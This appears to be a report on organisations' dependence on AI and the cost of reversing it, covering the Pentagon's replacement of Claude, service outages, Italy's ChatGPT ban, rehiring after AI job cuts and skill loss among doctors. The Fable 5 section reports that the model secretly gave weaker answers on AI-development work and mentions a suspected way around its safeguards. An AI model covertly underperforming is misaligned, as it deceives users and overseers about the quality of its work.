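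The State Department, by contrast, accepted a worse tool in order to switch quickly. It moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model with information only up to May 2024, as TechRadar reported in *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* (2026). The switch was easy because few workflows depend on a chatbot.

### From one approved model to several

When Hegseth gave his order, Claude was the only model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had defence contracts, and xAI had its new approval, but none had a model in daily use there. The department therefore had to install and test a replacement as the deadline approached. It also had no experience of how another model would handle the same intelligence reports, so it could not predict which workflows would break.

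Michael also called relying on one model a mistake, even without a dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The department now wants several models on its networks. If a second model is already certified and in use, the next forced switch could skip the longest wait. A second model should also strengthen the department's negotiating position, because a supplier is less able to insist on its terms when the customer can leave.

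The policy doesn't remove the work of rebuilding. Suppose Maven has fifty workflows adjusted for ChatGPT, and nobody has run them on Google's Gemini. The department could change models in an afternoon and still spend months finding out what had stopped working. To avoid this, it would have to test its important workflows regularly on a second model and pay for that testing even in years when nothing goes wrong. It would also need a supplier willing to help with a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered such help before the ban, and the department required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier that goes bankrupt can't help with a handover or keep providing its model, which is one reason financial regulators ask for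 exit plans.

Having several suppliers also gives little protection against a problem they share. A choice of four models would not help if all the leading companies refused the same use. On the day of the ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had the same red lines on military use as Anthropic. OpenAI then signed a deal for classified work within hours, and added limits on surveillance after a public backlash, Scientific American reported.

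The ban also narrows that choice, because it excludes one of the main candidates when the department wants access to whichever model is best this month. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials urged the court in October to reconsider, citing the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The officials supported Anthropic, but the California court had also noted that the government was discussing work with Mythos.

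The work stayed with AI throughout. Good substitutes for Claude were always on sale, so the case provides little evidence of what would happen if the Pentagon had to do without language models altogether. What evidence there is comes from the return to Excel, which happened at a favourable time. The department had used Claude only since 2024, so most of its analysts had learned their jobs without it.

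The amount of work may be a greater obstacle than lost skill. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. People who remember how to do that analysis would need many more colleagues to match that rate. The habit of using AI is also spreading. One official told Vincent that he no longer accepts work from his staff unless they have run it through AI at least once.

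## Outages, bans and recovery times

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude, but users may have a few hours' warning or none when an AI service breaks down or a government blocks it. Their response gives some idea of how much they depend on the service in the short run. Such interruptions are useful to researchers because users don't choose them, whereas the first people to give up an AI tool voluntarily would probably be those who needed it least.

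### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted from the next day until late April. ChatGPT was four months old then, and programmers now rely on far more capable tools, so the episode is mostly of historical interest. Economists also drew a striking number from the ban, which their later work doesn't support.

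Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. GitHub is a website where programmers store code, and it logs each change they make. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Austria and France after the ban from the change in Italy over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

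On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. Over the next three working days, the difference was too small to detect. Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably released less because they spent time finding these workarounds.

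The halving involves very few people. On an ordinary day, only about 2.4% of these programmers released anything. The sample had roughly 960 Italians with an organisation, so about a dozen fewer of them made a release each day. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall, and no measure showed a clear fall among programmers without an organisation.

A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no overall fall in output in this larger sample. Users with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The one clear loss was in resolving reported bugs and requests. Italian users were about a third less likely to close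 one on a given day, and the drop was mostly among people with older accounts.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with wrong answers, and perhaps distracting them too. The age of an account is a crude measure of experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studies the same ban using France and Portugal for comparison, warns that differences between the countries' users could bias the estimates. Still, given the 2024 results, the ban can't be used as evidence that programmers lose half their output without AI.

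There was also little reason to expect a large effect, because GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, still worked in Italy, as did the new chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban therefore shows only the effect of losing one tool among several, which was at most a few days of disruption.

### Outages as natural experiments

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) catalogues 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 interrupted developers' use of models from 17 companies for between an hour and a day, and lasted 3.6 hours on average. At least one of the 17 companies was having such an interruption in about 14% of all hours.

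Customers seldom learn what caused an outage. Wu found no root cause in 95% of the companies' status reports. When companies did give a cause for these interruptions, the most common was a failure at the underlying cloud provider, at 27%. An insurer with two AI suppliers may therefore lose both at once if they run on the same cloud, and it may not be able to find out in advance whether they do.

Wu then matched the outages to records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs compete to profit from small price differences. The records show when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate an outage's effect on building software from its effect on running it. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 66% two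 days later and seems to have risen above normal the day after that. The loss over the four days was about 15%, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 31%. Existing programs kept doing this kind of trading at 99% of their normal rate during outages.

This suggests that people postponed much of the work and lost some of it. The evidence is indirect because a blockchain doesn't show who uses AI, and it is mixed because releases on a second network, Base, fell by some measures but not by others. But the difference between using AI to build a system and using it to run one matters to anyone planning for an outage. Suppose an insurer used AI to write ordinary software that calculates payments. In an outage, the payments continue and only improvements to the software have to wait. If the insurer instead uses a model to read every claim as it arrives, the reading stops as soon as the model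 is unavailable.

An outage can benefit people other than the AI's users. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compares five-minute periods during the outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. During outages, private investors traded 5.6% less by volume and made 6.3% fewer trades, prices were about 9% less volatile, and trading was slightly cheaper. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas at the same time, so they overreact together. The data don't identify individual accounts, and if some investors switched to another chatbot, the study would underestimate the effect of losing AI.

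Some users seem to keep part of the benefit when an AI tool is unavailable. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. Those workers answered customers themselves, with suggestions from the assistant that they could learn from. A claims handler who only approves a model's decisions has less opportunity to learn.

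These studies measure output but not how people cope without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off some tasks until they could use AI again, abandoned others and accepted worse writing. Several had underestimated how long their work would take, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to fit it in. But some found colleagues more helpful than the AI, and participants felt they understood their own work better.

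Ten volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is. One of them said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Most voluntary studies would miss people in her position and so tend to understate dependence. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's December 2024 outage, describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. But people who post about an outage are likely to be the ones who minded it most, so online complaints probably overstate dependence.

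### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Most of these interruptions were short enough to wait out. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had released to the public, on 9 June 2026, and users lost it three days later for nearly three weeks. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, because officials believed there was a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic removed the model for everyone because it had no means of checking its users' nationality, as Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) explains. By 9:59 pm, software that called Fable 5 received an error directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

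Customers thus had less than five hours on a June evening to prepare. Anthropic moved new chats to each user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). The company advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products to switch to another model. Nobody seems to have measured how many users accepted Opus 4.8, went to a rival or waited.

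The harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models except the closely related Mythos 5 still worked. The same order against a model that firms had used for two years would have been a much harder test. But the order showed that a government can withdraw a model from customers in many countries in one evening, for reasons unrelated to anything they did. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty.

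Fable 5 returned on different terms at the start of July, after an absence that IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* put at 19 days. A new filter blocked sensitive requests, and Anthropic warned that it might also block legitimate coding work. Mehta's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on the model and had to pay for each use from 8 July. The price was twice that of Opus 4.8, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026).

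Users also complained that the model had become worse. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the filter for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. No one has verified those figures. Even so, a company that had decided to wait for Fable 5 should not have assumed that the disruption was over once the model was available again. It needed to check whether the model could still do the company's work at an affordable price.

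A service can also get worse without an outage. Before the suspension, developers discovered from Anthropic's documentation that Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing advanced language models. AI Central reported that Anthropic apologised and promised to make such changes visible. Customers can start their recovery plan when an outage occurs, but they may not notice for weeks if a model gets worse without warning.

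### How continuity planners set a recovery time

Organisations have long planned for fires, floods and power cuts, and the same methods work for an AI outage. Under the international standard, ISO 22301, an organisation lists the activities behind its products and services and judges how the damage would grow if each one stopped. The maximum tolerable period of disruption is how long an activity can be stopped before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery time objective must fall within that period. It is the organisation's target time for resuming the activity at a minimum acceptable capacity, which may be below normal. The organisation then works out which people, systems and suppliers the activity needs, and runs exercises to test the plan.

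Take an office that receives 1,000 insurance claims a day. With AI it can handle 1,100, and without AI its staff can handle 300.

The first step is to list the activities separately, because some can wait longer than others. Paying claims that the office has already approved may need no AI. Finding a hotel for a family whose house has burned down can't wait until tomorrow, so the office should reserve staff for it. Deciding ordinary claims can wait a little, and the rest of the example is about those claims.

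The second step is to find the maximum tolerable period of disruption. Without AI, the backlog grows by 1,000 − 300 = 700 claims a day. Suppose managers know from past storms that complaints and missed legal deadlines rise sharply once the backlog passes 2,100 claims. The backlog reaches that size after 2,100 ÷ 700 = 3 days.

When the AI returns, the office can handle only 100 more claims a day than it receives, so it needs seven days to clear the backlog from each day of outage.

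| Length of the outage | Backlog when the AI returns | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 hours of an eight-hour day | About 320 | About 3 |
| 1 day | 700 | 7 |
| 3 days | 2,100 | 21 |
| 5 days | 3,500 | 35 |
| 19 days | 13,300 | 133 |
| The AI never returns | Grows by 700 a day | Never |

A five-day outage would still cause delays that customers notice a month after the supplier declared the problem solved. The time needed to restore the service is therefore a poor measure of how long the office takes to recover.

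In the third step, the office sets its recovery time objective below three days. Two days would be sensible, because it leaves a day to spare if the repair takes longer than planned. The office also needs to consider its minimum acceptable capacity. If it can handle 800 claims a day with a backup model, it has resumed work but is still falling behind by 200 a day. It needs to handle at least 1,000 a day to stop the backlog growing.

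The three-day limit also holds only if the office starts with no backlog. If a second outage begins ten days after a three-day outage ends, the office will have cleared only 1,000 of the 2,100 claims. It can then accept only 1,000 more, so it reaches its limit in less than a day and a half. AI services fail often enough to make this a realistic worry.

The office could pay for more AI capacity or train more staff to handle claims by hand. With enough AI capacity for 1,200 claims a day, it would clear the backlog from a five-day outage in 17.5 days instead of 35, but it could still tolerate only three days without AI. With enough trained staff to handle 650 claims a day by hand, its backlog would grow half as fast during an outage, and it could tolerate six days. Extra AI capacity is probably cheaper, but it helps only after the outage ends.

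Finally, the office has to test the fallback. The figure of 300 claims a day may be a manager's guess, or date from before half the team left. If an exercise shows that staff can handle only 200, the backlog grows by 800 a day and the limit falls from three days to about two and a half. An exercise may also show that the paper forms are out of date or that nobody has permission to approve payments by hand, which are easy problems to fix when the system is working.

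### Exit plans under EU law

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must plan for losing a supplier permanently as well as for outages. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires an exit strategy for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house. Its contract must require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

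The firm must document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year. The act covers digital services in general, so an insurer that buys an online AI model to decide claims would normally have to follow these rules if the function is important enough.

These sensible requirements would have helped many organisations prepare for a change like the Pentagon's, where the old supplier could keep working while others took over. They offer less protection against an order like the one that stopped Fable 5, because a supplier can't honour a contract's promise of a year's transition if its government forbids it to provide the service. To prepare for such an order, the insurer needs an alternative that already works.

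Financial supervisors have worried mainly about many firms depending on the same few companies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a disruption at a major AI provider could threaten the wider financial system if customers couldn't switch quickly to another. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, raised similar concerns that October. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the country's financial regulators for waiting to see what happened, and called for AI-specific stress tests.

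The EU act also lets the European authorities oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If an insurer uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model through one of these clouds, the authorities oversee the cloud provider, but not the developer's decision to change or withdraw the model.

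### Testing whether people could do the work alone

A recovery time objective is a target for restoring a system, so it is of no use in the last row of the table, where the AI never returns. A substitute model would solve the problem, and most exit plans rely on one. But an office could meet all its recovery targets, change suppliers every year for practice and still be unable to return the work to people. An afternoon's exercise won't reveal this, because staff can get through it by working hard and leaving the difficult files for the next day.

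To find out whether it could end its reliance on AI, the office should run its fallback without AI for several weeks. It can test this on part of its work, for example by sending 300 randomly chosen claims a day to a group of 30 handlers and letting the AI deal with the other 700. The choice should be random because managers would otherwise be tempted to give the group easy claims. The 30 handlers must not use AI for anything, including drafting letters and looking up policy terms. Oh and colleagues offered their participants software that blocked AI websites, in case they found it hard to abstain. An office would be wise to block access from the start.

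The length of the test matters because people may postpone work when they expect the AI to return, as they did in the diary study and as the Ethereum traders seem to have done. Handlers who know the AI will be back on Friday can put their worst files aside until then. Over six weeks, these files become a backlog that the office can count. Overtime and help from other departments also become harder to sustain.

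Each week, the office should record the group's throughput, errors and staffing. Throughput includes the number of claims the group finishes and the number it has put aside. To measure errors, an experienced assessor can recheck a sample of decisions from the group and from the AI without knowing which is which. The staffing record should include overtime, sick leave and help from colleagues outside the group, because a team of 30 that borrows ten people every afternoon is working with more than 30.

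Suppose the handlers each finish ten claims a day in the first week, which matches the 300 in the continuity plan. By the fifth week, overtime has ended, the difficult files have come due, and the average has fallen to eight. At that rate, the office would need 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 handlers to do all the work without AI, and it has 30. The plan was right that the office could survive three days, but the test shows that giving up AI would take 95 more trained handlers. Any estimate of how long going back would take should include the time needed to find and train them.

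Such a test costs money, and some customers wait longer for a decision while it runs. The office could limit the cost by testing one type of claim at a time. It would need to repeat the test every year or two, though, because the result depends on handlers who learned the work before the office used AI, and fewer of them remain each year.

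## Rehiring after AI job cuts

Some employers have already brought people back to do work they had given, or meant to give, to AI. An Australian bank, a Swedish payments company and an American carmaker don't quite fit the description news reports often give them as a group, that they replaced people with AI and had to rehire them. None of the three gave up AI.

### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff's union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (IBTimes UK, *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*). Staff disputed this, describing rising call numbers, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones (Finance Sector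 Union, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*). The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 a week while customers made 3,000 more, the staff would still have been busier than before.

The bank withdrew the 45 cuts on 21 August. It apologised and told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that calls would keep increasing for several months.

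Staff could stay in their current jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment, so this was more a cancelled dismissal than a rehiring. The phone service also kept working throughout because the bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff. The bank doesn't seem to have published the cost, which would include the overtime and any exit payments. The remaining harm was mostly distress, as some of the 45 had worked there for decades and had spent weeks worrying about how to pay their bills.

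### Klarna

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. These agents worked for outside contractors. He later said Klarna had laid nobody off and had only stopped using some outsourced agents, CX Dive reported.

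In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that Klarna's new hiring scheme had two freelance agents so far. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and its own enthusiastic customers, so it wasn't looking for the agents it had stopped using. Many readers nonetheless took Siemiatkowski's remarks to mean that Klarna was restoring its old workforce.

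Klarna's customers had been able to reach people all along. Heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that several thousand outsourced advisers still handled Klarna's enquiries, and that the company wanted to eventually replace them with its own recruits. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a human.

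Klarna's use of AI then grew. CX Dive, citing Siemiatkowski, reported that by the third quarter of 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. That quarter, Klarna spent $53 million on customer service and operations, up from $44 million a year earlier. The increase is a poor estimate of the cost of going back to human agents, because it covers much more than a small pilot and Klarna's revenue was at a record high.

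Klarna took about 15 months to change its mind, from the February announcement to the pilot. That doesn't show how long the company would have needed to rebuild a service staffed by 700 more people.

### Ford

Over three years, Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 veteran engineers, some of them from its suppliers, rather than dismissing workers en masse and then rehiring them. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford has not said all of these engineers had lost their jobs to AI.

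Ford neglected what its veteran engineers knew. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, told reporters that the company had wrongly expected to get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements (quoted in Motor1). According to Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*, the veterans had often never written down their experience, so the AI's training data didn't include it.

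Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that Ford's veteran engineers now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses an AI camera system to check assembly work in 33 plants. It has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered validation tests, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*.

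Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality. Its recalls cost $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but recalls have many causes, and Ford has not said how much of that cost came from its use of AI. The company still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, and its chief operating officer couldn't say when recalls would start to fall. Cars designed under the old process are still on the road, so Ford will keep paying for their faults long after improving its design reviews.

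| | Commonwealth Bank | Klarna | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had cut | 45 jobs, announced but soon withdrawn | About 700 outsourced agents' worth of work | No mass dismissal; it had neglected its veterans' knowledge |
| Who came back | The same staff, if they wished | New freelancers, two at first | 350 veterans, some new to Ford |
| Time | Weeks | About 15 months until a pilot began | Three years of hiring and promotion |
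| AI afterwards | No sign that the bank withdrew the bot | More than before | More than before |

### What the surveys measure

Several surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but their publishers all sell to employers. *The AI hiring paradox* comes from Robert Half, a recruitment agency that earns money when companies hire. Orgvue, which published *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) and *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), sells workforce-planning software. Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), sells career support for dismissed staff and planning tools for their employers. Gartner (2026) sells research and advice to managers.

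| Publisher | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | About 2,000 hiring managers | 32% cut a role because of AI and later refilled it |
| Orgvue, 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories | 39% had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Orgvue, 2026 | 300 human resources managers in the United States | 32% of organisations that cut jobs to save money with AI had rehired |
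| Careerminds | 600 human resources staff whose organisations had made layoffs in the past year | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles cut because of AI |
| Gartner | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI |

Two of these surveys reported a figure of 32%, but for different groups. Orgvue's is a share of the organisations that had cut jobs to save money with AI. Robert Half's seems to be a share of all the managers it surveyed, although some news reports treat it as a share of those who had cut roles. In Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 managers, 34% of those who had eliminated positions had added them back, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

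If Robert Half's figure covers all managers, it looks high. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported that AI had reduced their workforce. The figures could both be right, though, because a manager who cut and refilled one post at a firm of 5,000 people would count towards Robert Half's 32% but might not report a reduction to McKinsey. Robert Half's figure therefore can't show what share of the lost jobs came back.

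The 2025 Orgvue survey measured regret, not rehiring. It is also unclear what respondents regretted. The press release refers to "wrong decisions about those redundancies", which could include dismissing the wrong people, while the full report, *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025), describes the redundancies themselves as the wrong decision.

The Careerminds survey is the most useful for judging reversibility because it covered cost. About 31% of respondents found that bringing the roles back cost more than cutting them had saved, 42% broke even and 27% saved money overall. Careerminds nevertheless claims in its headline that 75% found the cuts cost more than they saved, which seems to count those who broke even as having lost money. The figures reflect the impressions of human resources staff and leave out lost productivity and morale. A report in PropertyCasualty360 (2026) then described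 the refilled roles as rehired employees, though a company can fill an old role with somebody new.

In its most quoted forecast, Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Its survey of 321 leaders doesn't test this forecast, because the published result covers only how many had cut staff. Gartner (2025) had earlier predicted that half of the organisations expecting large cuts in customer service would abandon their plans, which would leave them with no cuts to reverse.

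There is also some doubt about whether AI caused the cuts. NJBIA reported that in a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial problems. A company that cut jobs because sales were weak and refilled them when sales recovered might therefore appear in these surveys as a failure of AI. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, 38% of managers who had restored roles gave higher demand as a reason, and the same share said the AI needed more human checking than expected.

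Employment records avoid some of these problems because they show whom a company took back. A report based on data from 2.4 million workers at 142 companies found a steady recent rise in rehiring, according to TechSpot. This supports the idea that former staff are returning more often, but it doesn't establish that they had left because of AI.

### Why going back looks easier than it is

Companies have more reason to announce successful reversals than failed ones. Ford explained its hiring in the same week it came first in the quality survey. A company that tried to rebuild a department but couldn't find the staff would probably not publicize it, and one that never noticed its service getting worse would have no reversal to announce.

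Most of the known reversals also happened early. In Careerminds' survey, 18% of organisations began rehiring within three months, another 52% within six, and 2% after more than a year. But Careerminds questioned only people whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so almost no slow reversals could appear. An organisation that rehired within six months could still find colleagues who remembered the work, and many of its former staff may still have been looking for jobs. Employers that have stopped hiring juniors will also have fewer trained ones the longer they wait to rehire.

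Rehiring staff doesn't necessarily restore the old way of working. Suppose an insurer's handlers used to receive claims by phone and post, enter them in a case system and approve payments up to £5,000. The insurer then switches to AI, sending every claim straight to a model, cancelling the case system and removing the handlers' authority to pay. When complaints rise, it hires ten people to check the model's refusals. The insurer now records ten restored jobs, but if the model fails, these people will receive no claims and have no authority to pay any.

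Many employers that rehire may do so to have people oversee AI, which may bring them no closer to ending their reliance on it. Robert Half found that 38% of the American managers who had refilled roles cited an unexpected need for human oversight or quality control. The research firm Forrester expects employers to reverse about half of the layoffs they blamed on AI, but mostly by hiring cheaper workers abroad.

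An employer that cuts jobs may not know what work it has lost. In Orgvue's 2026 survey, 23% of companies that made layoffs had relied on general assumptions about AI instead of analysing the particular roles. Staff often do useful work that isn't in their job descriptions, such as calming a regular customer or spotting that two forms contradict each other. Managers who didn't know about this work when they cut the job will probably leave it out of the new job advertisement.

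### What determines the cost

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was probably the cheapest of the three because so little time had passed. Time matters partly because former staff find other jobs. Suppose an insurer dismisses 40 claims handlers, and each month a tenth of those still available take work they won't leave. Then 36 would be available after one month, about eight after 15 months, and about one after three years. This is another reason to keep the staff on while testing the model.

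Whether an employer can reach its former staff also depends on how it employed them. Klarna's old agents worked for contractors, so the company could have bought more of their time without finding each person. This works only while the contractors have other customers for the agents to serve. Klarna's 2024 announcement made the share price of the world's largest call-centre operator fall sharply, presumably because investors feared that many clients would do the same. If many clients did, the contractors would dismiss their agents too.

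Written procedures make it cheaper to train replacements, but Ford had written design requirements and still needed its veterans. Klarna's chatbot handled questions covered by its documents and passed the others to people. Companies tend to automate the documented part of a job first, so when they dismiss the staff, they often lose the knowledge that nobody wrote down. Asking departing staff to record how they handle unusual cases would help, though people about to lose their jobs may not be motivated to do it well.

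## Skill loss among doctors and programmers

An organisation can lose skills without dismissing anyone. Experienced staff may get worse at work they have handed to AI, though they might recover with some practice. New staff who have always used AI may never learn the work. They would then need the whole training, which takes years in some professions and requires people who can still teach it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

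Much of the worry about skill loss comes from one study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use the procedure to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The main comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.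 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń's team suspects that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and less motivated without it. But the study compares two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The mix of patients changed, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the people on the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment may have missed important differences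 between the patients.

The results with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain this drop if the tool helps, as trials suggest, although the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the fall may be a return to normal. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, while the two centres that started at around 22% dropped much less. A centre that has an unusually good three months is likely to have a more ordinary three next, with or without AI. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation to the possible causes and treats the finding as an early signal, which seems right.

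### What happened when doctors in Norway stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial tests reversibility more directly, because its doctors used AI for a while and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

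| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors performed about as well at the end as at the start. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their results afterwards were almost the same as before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors hadn't lost skill, but they don't seem to have learned much from the tool either.

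Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland could have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians performed their final colonoscopies an average of about four months after their AI-assisted ones. If their unaided work had suffered, it had probably mostly recovered by then.

The trial is weak evidence of recovery because it never measured whether unaided work got worse while the doctors were using AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The uncertainty also allows for a lasting fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

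Pedersen's team also discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors who used AI for some colonoscopies maintained their detection rates in those they did without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide some loss. The evidence from colonoscopy therefore doesn't establish that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills, and it gives some reason to think that they could recover any loss within months.

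### Which skills pilots kept

Airlines have used automation for much longer than hospitals. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off more and more of the automation. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reported that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating a mental picture of the flight, and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

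If this holds in other jobs, a claims handler who returns to manual work after two years of using AI might still fill in forms quickly but fail to notice that a repair invoice is dated before the flood. A manager who tracked only the handler's speed would not detect the problem.

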